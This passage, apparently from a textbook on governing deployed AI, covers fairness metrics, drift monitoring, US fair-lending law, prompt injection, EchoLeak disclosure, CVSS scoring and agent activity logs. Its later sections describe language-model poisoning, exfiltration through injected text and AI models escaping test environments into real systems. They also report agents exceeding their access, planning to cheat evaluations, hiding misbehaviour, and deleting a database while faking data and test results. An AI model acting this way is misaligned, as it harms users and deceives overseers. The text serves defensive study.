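These goals can conflict even if the model works as designed. Suppose 80% of group A and 70% of group B would repay, and the model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.5, each equal to the actual repayment rate among people with that score in both groups. These rates imply that 75% of group A and 50% of group B have the higher score. If the lender approves only applicants who score 0.9, it approves 84% of those who would repay in group A and 64% in group B. The scores are calibrated, but the equal opportunity difference is minus 20 points and the selection-rate ratio is 0.67.

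To close the gap among good payers, the lender would have to approve 56% of the group B applicants who score 0.5 while refusing every group A applicant with that score. People with the same estimated risk would then receive different decisions because of their group, which anti-discrimination law may prohibit. A better model would narrow the gap, but only perfect prediction or equal repayment rates would remove the conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved more generally in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that, outside those two cases, no score can be calibrated in both groups and also give good payers the same average score in each group and bad payers the same average score in each.

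Each measure also has a weakness. The selection-rate ratio does not account for real differences in risk. The equal opportunity difference relies on repayment records, which may be missing or distorted. Calibration is easy to achieve with an uninformative score. A model that gave everyone in group B a score of 0.7 would be calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.8 would refuse the entire group. The committee therefore has to decide before release which measure takes priority and what it will tolerate in the others, because a lender that chooses after an alert can pick whichever measure looks best.

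### How many applications it takes

A lower approval rate in one group may be chance. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, with p as the approval rate of both groups combined:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

With 4,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, z is 0.15/0.0176, or about 8.5, far above the 1.96 that corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm. A smaller lender with the same approval rates but only 250 applications a month, 50 of them from group B, gets a z of 1.9, so it could not rule out luck even though the harm is the same.

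However, this test is flawed as a monitor because it checks for any difference between the groups, and they already differed at release, when z was about 3.4 and the committee accepted the gap. It is more useful to test whether the gap has grown beyond the accepted six points. For the larger lender, the extra nine points divided by a standard error of about 1.7 points give a z of 5.2. For the smaller lender, z is only 1.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the smaller lender would need about 1,500 applications, which is six months of business.

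Monitoring the inputs would work much better. With only 50 group B applicants in each of two samples, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a difference at the 5% level when D is at least about 0.27, and the fault produces a D of 0.60. A broken data feed changes a large share of the recorded incomes, but only some of those errors turn an approval into a refusal. One month of income data is therefore enough to detect the fault in group B, while the group's approval rate would take half a year to show it clearly. Pooling several months helps detect gradual change but delays the detection of sudden change.

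### Where the usual thresholds come from

The PSI limits of 0.1 and 0.25 are rules of thumb from credit scoring, repeated in textbooks such as Edward Lewis's *An Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994). These limits do not account for sample size. Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo showed in *Statistical Properties of the Population Stability Index* (2020) that the index varies by chance according to the number of applicants and bands. If nothing has changed and the release sample is large, its average value is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of current applicants. For 50 applicants and ten bands, that is 0.18, so a small group would exceed 0.1 in most months by chance alone. For 5,000 applicants it is about 0.002, so a PSI of 0.05 would be a real change even though it is below the 0.1 limit. The index cannot show whether such a change matters.

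The four-fifths rule comes from US employment law. It treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Even in employment law, the rule was only a guide to enforcement. Under the Guidelines, agencies could act on smaller differences that were statistically and practically significant, and discount larger ones based on small numbers.

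Lenders borrowed the 0.80 threshold, and it has the same defects in lending. At the smaller lender, the monthly ratio would fall below 0.80 about one month in five even if the model's true ratio were still 0.90. With the income fault present, the ratio would stay above 0.80 about one month in three. The result also depends on whether the analyst compares approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 98% and 90% give a ratio of 0.92, well above the threshold, although applicants in the second group are five times as likely to be refused.

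### Disparate impact in US law

The four-fifths rule was a tool for applying the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the business either cannot justify it or could meet the same need with a less harmful alternative. Disparate treatment, by contrast, requires intent. The distinction matters for AI because a faulty data feed can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

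US federal agencies have largely abandoned the disparate impact doctrine since April 2025, when an executive order told them to give its enforcement low priority, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program explains. For credit, the decisive step was a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, published on 22 April 2026 and in effect since 21 July, that amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had referred to an "effects test" for discrimination since 1977, but it now states that the Act provides no such test. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a neutral criterion remains unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that the Office of the Comptroller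 of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August.

The CFPB argues that the statute's wording does not cover effects. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies that Congress borrowed the phrase "on the basis of" from employment law with the effects test in mind, and left it unchanged through decades of consistent interpretation. The courts will have to decide. The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the rule in the District of Columbia, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC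 is counsel in the second suit as well as a commentator on the rule.

For now, liability for disparate impact depends on the type of loan and the state. Disparate-impact claims are still available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and home improvement loans, because the Supreme Court recognised them in 2015. For ordinary personal loans, a plaintiff must use state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has written to lenders to remind them of the state's law.

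In employment, the Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that this opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has since approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote on 8 December was two to one and that the rescission includes the four-fifths rule.

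A US lender can therefore no longer present 0.80 as the government's standard, and it was never quite the standard for lending. The lender can still use 0.80 as an internal alert threshold if the committee explains why it suits the lender's volume and losses. Despite the change in the law, the lender still has a commercial reason for an alert, because it loses business whenever the model refuses a creditworthy applicant.

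### Access to data on protected groups

The lender cannot calculate any of the group measures without knowing who belongs to which group. EU data protection law prohibits processing especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act created a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias.

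The Digital Omnibus widened this legal basis, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says now covers bias detection and correction in AI models and systems more generally. The Commission's November 2025 proposal named deployers as well as providers, which matters here because the lender, not its vendor, holds the live applications. The amendment permits the processing only where it is strictly necessary, and does not require anyone to do it. An organisation must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. If it does use sensitive data, it must replace names with codes, control access, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time.

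The lender could use synthetic data to test how the model treats applicants with a zero income, but this would not reveal that the supplier had started sending zeros for 60% of the real applicants in group B. The lender could instead keep the group codes in a separate file that loan officers and the model cannot read, and have one analyst join it to the applicants' other records each month to calculate the rates.

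In the US, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants for most personal loans about race or sex, although mortgage lenders must collect such data. NCLC notes that the 2026 rule did not change the provisions on what lenders may ask. Lenders that cannot ask often estimate race or ethnicity from an applicant's surname and neighbourhood. The standard method takes the probability that someone with that surname belongs to each group, multiplies it by the share of that group living in the area, and rescales the results to sum to one.

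Errors in these estimates distort the measured gap. If one in five of the people labelled group B belonged to group A and were approved at group A's rate, the lender would measure an approval rate of 45% for group B instead of 42%, and a ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.74. Jiahao Chen and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that assigning each person to the most likely group can also exaggerate a disparity, for instance when the neighbourhoods that determine the label also affect the outcome.

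One argument against collecting group data at all is that people who have it may act on it. The EEOC relied partly on that argument when it voted on 8 December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, replied that erasing the data would only make discrimination harder to prove. The argument has some merit where managers see the data, but it is much weaker where only an analyst can open the file. A lender without any group data would have only the overall PSI of 0.10 to go on.

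### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The model's prediction covers two years, so the lender may not know a loan's final outcome for that long. In the meantime, the lender can track early signs, such as a missed payment in the first 90 days, but these are imperfect substitutes and may differ between groups.

The 240 extra refusals a month will produce no repayment records, and the records the lender does get may be misleading. An applicant with a false zero has to look strong in every other respect to be approved, so those who are still approved should default less often than usual. A manager who followed only the default rate might conclude that the model had improved.

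Some monitoring software estimates accuracy without outcomes, using the model's own confidence. If a calibrated model gives an applicant a 0.9 chance of repaying, a prediction of repayment should be right nine times in ten. Averaging the chance of a correct prediction over all applicants gives the expected accuracy. The method assumes that P(Y | X), here the probability of repayment given an applicant's data, has not changed. In the lender's case it has, and the software would treat the low scores of people with false zeros as correct. The random sample of borderline approvals that the committee could have ordered at release would provide real outcomes. However, it would have to include applicants with scores as low as those that false zeros produce, and the lender would bear the extra defaults.

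### Testing again and again

If the lender tests 20 input fields in each of the two groups every month at the 5% level, those 40 tests will produce an average of two false alarms a month even when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then needs a z of about 3.2 instead of 1.96, and the chance of any false alarm in a month is at most 5%. The larger lender's z of 5.2 is still well above this limit, but the smaller lender's wait, already long, becomes longer. Seasonal changes also cause alarms that are statistically correct but useless. December's applicants differ from June's every year, so the lender should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

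Sequential detectors examine each case as it arrives instead of at the end of the month. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà described a widely used one, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). For the lender's decisions on group B, ADWIN works as follows.

1. Record each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0, and add it to a window of past decisions.
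2. Cut the window into an older part of n₀ decisions and a newer part of n₁, and calculate the difference between their approval rates. Repeat this for other possible cuts.
3. For each cut, calculate the limit ε = √( (1/2m) ln(4n/δ) ), where n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm at each step.
4. If a difference exceeds its limit, report a change and drop the oldest decisions until no cut exceeds its limit.
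5. Otherwise keep the whole window. As it grows, ADWIN can detect smaller changes.

If the window holds 3,000 group B decisions from before the fault and δ is 0.002, a common default, ADWIN would typically detect the fall from 54% to 42% after about 670 more decisions. The larger lender would make that many in roughly 20 days, and the smaller one in more than 13 months. ADWIN saves the analyst from choosing a window length, but it still detects changes slowly when there are few cases. Because δ applies at each step, the chance of a false alarm over a whole year can be higher than δ.

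João Gama and colleagues proposed an older detector, DDM, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It tracks the model's error rate, issues a warning when the rate rises about two standard deviations above its lowest point and declares drift at three. DDM works well for a spam filter whose users correct mistakes within minutes, but a lender learns of errors on two-year loans too late for it to be useful.

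### Evidence from deployed systems

Drift often does no harm. A field that the model hardly uses may change, or new applicants may resemble a group for whom the model was already accurate. Ali Kore and colleagues studied drift in 239,235 chest X-rays in *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data* (2024). COVID-19 changed the images enough for drift detectors to pick up, but the diagnostic model's performance barely changed. They concluded that performance alone is a poor guide to whether data have drifted, and that detection depends heavily on sample size. Drift alone is also a poor guide to whether performance has changed, so a drift alert should lead to an inquiry rather than automatic retraining.

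Vallijah Subasri and colleagues tried to separate harmful data shifts from harmless ones in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025). They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital. Their monitor, which worked without outcome data, found harmful shifts linked to factors including patients' age, the type of hospital and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift improved its predictions during the pandemic. Because the study replayed past records, it does not show whether hospital staff would have responded to the alerts.

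Such evaluations are uncommon. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, found by screening 2,131 records from six databases and then adding studies from citations and recent conferences. Many of the 44 propose an architecture or prototype, and fewer test it over a long period in real use. The choice of studies depended partly on judgment. At the full-text stage, the two screeners' agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion.

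One system in the review, built for cybersecurity, combines PSI and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with changes in how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. Its developers reported that it detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests per second. At that rate, it receives more than 41,000 requests in 18 seconds, while the lender would need eight months to collect that many cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a lender could detect drift.

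Two other studies in the review bear more directly on the lender's choices. The developers of the Augur tool introduced artificial drift before release and checked which measures tracked the resulting loss of performance. One measure was better for detecting early signs of change, while another was better for building up steadier evidence of lasting decline. A lender could do the same by setting some incomes in its test data to zero and seeing which alerts respond. The second study addressed what happens after an alert, when staff know that something has changed but not why. The researchers drew a causal map of the system and its surroundings, then attributed a share of the observed change to each possible source. Nirujan and colleagues see this as a way to distinguish a parsing error from seasonal variation and to avoid needless retraining.

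Language models are harder to monitor because their inputs and outputs are free text, which has no natural bands. The supplier may also change the model without changing its name. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, then used a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a range of deliberate alterations with a median probability of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from the reference, though a difference does not necessarily mean the answers are worse. A customer of a closed model has no reference copy, but it can save the model's answers to a fixed set of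 prompts at release and compare new answers with them every month.

Bias in a chatbot's answers also needs a different measure, since there are usually no approvals to count. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI changed only the user's name in requests to ChatGPT and used another language model to compare the answers. They drew on millions of real conversations, which the second model could analyse without researchers reading them. Fewer than 1% of the differences associated with names reflected a harmful stereotype. OpenAI was assessing its own product with its own model, and ChatGPT has changed many times since. However, the method works without asking users about their ethnic origin.

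Public records of failures add little to this evidence. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 incidents recorded in the public AI Incident Database between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain problems for seven. The other six categories, which include bias and drift, accounted for nine in total. The paper also lists bias among the most prevalent failures, which contradicts its own counts. Huwyler attributes the low numbers to under-reporting, because organisations rarely disclose such failures. That is plausible for a case like the lender's, where each applicant sees one refusal and only the lender has the data to see a pattern.

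## Finding security vulnerabilities and unsafe agent behaviour

The false zeros in the lender's income data came from a supplier's mistake. Deliberate tampering with the feed would have produced the same drift measures, but the lender would have had a harder problem. Unlike a careless supplier, an attacker who sees one kind of tampering fail can try another. Huwyler describes drift as a chronic condition and an attack as an acute event.

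Drift monitoring and security testing also require different measurements. Let ℓ(x) be the harm that results when the system processes input x. A drift monitor estimates the average of ℓ(x) over actual applicants, while a security tester looks for the maximum of ℓ(x) over all the inputs an attacker could send. Random samples are good for estimating the average but poor for finding the maximum, so even 3,000 random cases without a failure set no upper limit on the harm from an input that someone has deliberately searched for.

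Attackers can also repeat their attempts. If a filter stops 99% of hostile documents, someone who sends 300 of them has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, even without learning from the failures. A 1% error rate would be excellent for the lender's income data, but it is poor for this filter if a single successful attack exposes every applicant's file.

### Where weaknesses enter a system

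Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to protect high-risk systems against attacks, including attacks on training data and on components that others have trained.

The main risk at the data stage is poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious records in a model's training data. Huwyler rates it as rare but severe. A large dataset does not always dilute a few bad records. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden fault, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The fault only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and subtler damage may be harder to cause. The lender's vendor should record where each batch of repayment records came from, so that it can remove a suspect batch and retrain.

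During the building stage, developers add components that other people made, such as software libraries, pre-trained models and connectors. Many AI assistants connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard introduced in November 2024 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around this standard. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of the others still had none in late November. A lender can't act on such news unless it has a list of the components in its systems, including those inside its vendors' products.

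The remaining weaknesses mostly concern language models, so suppose the lender also gives its loan officers an assistant that reads applicants' letters and payslips and drafts a summary. Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in what a model reads. Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, consider the indirect form especially dangerous because the instructions arrive inside a document or web page that the user has no reason to suspect. The lender can reject an income field that contains letters, but it has no equally strict rule for a covering letter because a language model may treat any text it receives as an instruction.

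An injection can make a model leak data, but leaks can also happen without one. A model may reproduce personal details from its training data, or its answers may let an outsider infer that a particular person's record was in that data. For a credit model, that inference could reveal that someone once had a loan.

Excessive permissions make all of these failures worse. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through tools, such as a browser, a database or an email account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to a user's machine that altered the system until the computer no longer worked. No attacker was involved, but the agent had more access than its task required.

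The software developer Simon Willison explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) that data theft becomes possible when one system has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The lender's assistant needs the first two to do its job, so the lender should remove the third. The lender should also limit the assistant to one applicant's file at a time.

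### From a threat model to a public notice

Security work on a system starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can already reach and which defences they would have to get past. For the lender's assistant, one attacker might be an applicant who can upload documents but can't log in, and who wants a favourable summary or other people's data.

Two public catalogues help a team think of such cases. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal at each step and the technique used to reach it. This makes it a good source of test scenarios, but Huwyler notes that it largely leaves out failures without an attacker, such as drift and unfairness. The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, from the software security non-profit OWASP, ranks the main types of weakness in these applications,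 with prompt injection first in the 2025 edition. Developers can use it as a checklist when they review a design. It covers the lender's assistant but not its credit model, which is not a language model. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025.

Adversarial testers then try to carry out the attacks in the threat model. They should keep every successful attack as a permanent test, because the weakness may return in a later version of the model. Such testing seems to be rare in research. Conti and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of language models in urban transport, and only one included even a partial vulnerability assessment. A company that turned one of these studies into a product might test more.

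Outsiders often find flaws that internal testers missed. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and both then publish. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files, went through this process in 2025. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could get internal data from Copilot by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything. The dates below come from *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) and the flaw's entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

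| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs builds a working demonstration and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the number CVE-2025-32711 |
| April | Microsoft makes its first repairs |
| May | Microsoft completes the fix on its own servers, so customers need do nothing |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory and Aim Labs publishes its research |

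The fix therefore took between 90 and 150 days from the report, depending on the exact dates in January and May. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its type, but the known data theft was Aim Labs' own demonstration. Outsiders can't check Microsoft's statement because the service runs on Microsoft's servers. The attack also left no sign that the user could see, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that no attacks had happened.

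### Triage and severity

A vendor that receives a report first has to triage it, which means reproducing the flaw, checking whether someone has already reported it, finding the team that owns the faulty part and deciding how urgent it is. CISA's entry for the Copilot flaw lists three facts that affect its urgency: no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total technical impact.

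Most vendors also calculate a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw 9.3, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, gave it 7.5, which counts as high. The two agreed on how easy the attack was. An attacker could reach the system over a network, with low complexity, no account and no action by the user, and version 3.1 of the system turns these answers into

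Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

They disagreed on the impact. The NVD counted only a high loss of confidentiality, worth 0.56:

6.42 × 0.56 + 3.89 ≈ 7.49, which the system rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft added a small loss of integrity, worth 0.22, meaning that an attacker could alter some data. It also judged that the attack crossed from one protected component into another, which brings in a different formula. Without a term that is negligible here, the calculation is

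L = 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.657

1.08 × [7.52 × (L − 0.029) + 3.89] ≈ 9.3.

The judgment about crossing components accounts for most of the gap, because changing it alone would raise the NVD's score to 8.6. That judgment is also hard to make for an assistant meant to read across mail, files and messages. CVSS scores still depend on the assessor's opinion of the inputs, even though the formula is exact.

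CVSS does not cover a model that rejects the wrong applicants, because such a model may not have lost any data or stopped working. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) argue in *CORTEX* that AI lacks an equivalent score for failures in general, and they propose one based on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. They sort failures into 29 groups, multiply likelihood by impact with extra weight on severe outcomes, and adjust the result for factors such as the setting and the applicable regulation. Their score covers more types of failure than CVSS, but it keeps the multiplication that Cox criticised in risk matrices, and the added factors give assessors more room to disagree.

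### Where CVE numbers fit badly

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known flaw in a product its own number, so that a researcher, a vendor and thousands of customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. In ordinary software, customers can also use the number to look up the affected versions and then install a later one.

The Copilot record shows how this fails for AI services. It gives a dash instead of a version and is tagged as covering a product that exists only as a hosted service. A customer can't use it to work out whether its staff were exposed, or for how long. In November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers, the record's automated forecast still ranked it as more likely to be exploited than 94% of others. A security team that ranked its work by that forecast would be looking at a problem it could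 do nothing about.

The flaw also fits awkwardly in its recorded category, CWE-74, a general class for software that fails to neutralise special elements in its input. In a database query, those elements are particular characters that a programmer can remove, but a hostile sentence in an email may contain only ordinary words. Microsoft could still repair the flaw, partly because the attack also depended on conventional software around the model.

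It is harder to assign a CVE number to a weakness in the model itself. Retraining may make a harmful response rarer without eliminating it, so there may be no clearly fixed version. Models adapted from the same base model may share the weakness under different names. Huwyler adds that CVE databases do not track how often models produce false or biased output. The lender would therefore find a connector's numbered flaw on the list, but probably not the unfairness in its vendor's credit model.

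### Repair times in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the activity themselves, according to Fortune (2026).

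Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company had resumed testing under new rules by 1 September, so the repair took at most six weeks from the start of the review. This is much faster than the Copilot fix, but Anthropic could stop its tests while it worked, whereas Microsoft had to repair a service that thousands of businesses were using. The six weeks also exclude the time before the review began. Kobie adds that Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the models' behaviour and changed its training as well as its security.

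AI has also made flaws easier to find, and repairs have not kept up. By late November, Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight, had a confirmed patch, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without confirming it, and others may have had little time to fix them.

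In response, Anthropic is shortening the time it gives developers before it publishes a flaw. For reports made from 1 January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for others, down from 90. If a developer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. The seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using is unchanged. Anthropic will agree to longer periods where a quick repair is impossible, as in some critical infrastructure.

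The reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so a private report does not keep the flaw secret for long. Suppose someone else has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw within 90 days, at a constant daily rate. The chance within 30 days is then 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%. But the argument depends on developers working faster. If the fix still takes 90 days, publishing on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker, when only some would have found it themselves. Anthropic acknowledges the added pressure on maintainers and says it will send a patch or other mitigation with its reports where possible. The backlog of unconfirmed patches suggests that this help will matter at least as much as the deadline.

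### Cathedral and Anthropic

Disclosure norms also govern how researchers look for flaws. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They got in through third-party business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages. Anthropic had not commissioned this test, but according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Cathedral worked under a programme in which Anthropic authorises outsiders to test its systems and report what they find.

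Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including some customers' business contact details. It denied that Cathedral's researchers had reached customers' conversations with Claude or the models' weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose all its activity and exaggerating the implications for national security, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. It presented the findings as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced companies.

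The two companies also describe the speed of the attack differently. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its software directly. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral counted only the successful route. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

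Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits if the finding looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Post's request. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. His assessment supports Cathedral's finding but doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. Permission from Anthropic would not automatically cover the suppliers' systems, and neither company has published the evidence an outsider would need, such as a full record of what the agents opened. In response to the report, Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

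### What activity logs can show

For an agent, that record is its activity log. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep these logs and make them available to investigators, along with documentation of the system and its tools. A useful log contains the instructions the agent received, the text it read, and each tool call with its result and time.

With this record, the lender can compare what its assistant did with what it was supposed to do. If a loan officer requests a summary of one application and the log shows the assistant opening 40 other files, the assistant has exceeded its instructions, even if the summary looks normal. An automated rule can catch this the same day. The text the assistant read just before opening those files may then show whether a document contained hostile instructions or the original request was ambiguous.

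Complete logs matter because serious cases can be very rare. Anthropic's review of 141,000 transcripts found three intrusions. If each appeared in just one transcript, a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal intentions that their actions alone leave unclear. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping software tests. They also cite a finding that strongly penalising such reasoning in training can lead a model to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Investigators should therefore treat the reasoning as a lead and check it against the recorded actions, even when it gives an innocent explanation.

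### Protecting the logs

An agent's own reports are even weaker evidence. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. He also said that it had covered up faults with invented data and false test results. The agent's message that the deleted data could not be recovered was also wrong. Anyone relying on the agent's reports would have been misled about the damage and how to fix it.

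The software that passes the agent's requests to its tools should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete it. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. For each new entry r_i, the logging software calculates

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i),

so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry. If someone alters entry 50, every fingerprint from the 50th onwards stops matching. A person with control of the whole log could recalculate them all, so the lender should copy the latest fingerprint every day to a separate system under different administrators. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action, so staff should also compare the log with the records of the databases and mail servers that the agent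 used.

Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is a short time for a two-year loan, where the first sign of tampering may be an unusual number of defaults in the second year. But the assistant's log would also contain text from thousands of payslips, which makes the log itself a target. The lender could keep the list of actions for the life of the loan and delete the copied documents much sooner, if the log retains a fingerprint of each document and the originals stay in the applicant's file.

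## Assigning responsibility among developers, users and overseers

An activity log is useful only if someone has the job of reading it. That job is hard to assign because few AI systems have a single maker. The lender's decisions depend on a payroll-data supplier, a credit bureau, the vendor, the developers of the vendor's software libraries, the lender's data team and its loan officers. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Buying a model makes this worse, because the lender decides on the loans while the people who understand the model work for another company.

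"Responsible" can also mean that a person does a task, approves it, answers for it or pays if it causes harm. For the income data, an analyst might run the monthly check and the risk committee might approve the threshold. The head of credit data would have to explain a missed fault, and an insurer might pay for it. Different people can hold these roles, but the arrangement fails if nobody answers for a task, or if the person who answers has no power over the people doing it. If the vendor contracts to cover the lender's losses, that changes only who pays, and the lender must still explain the refusal to the applicant.

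### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system they barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame.

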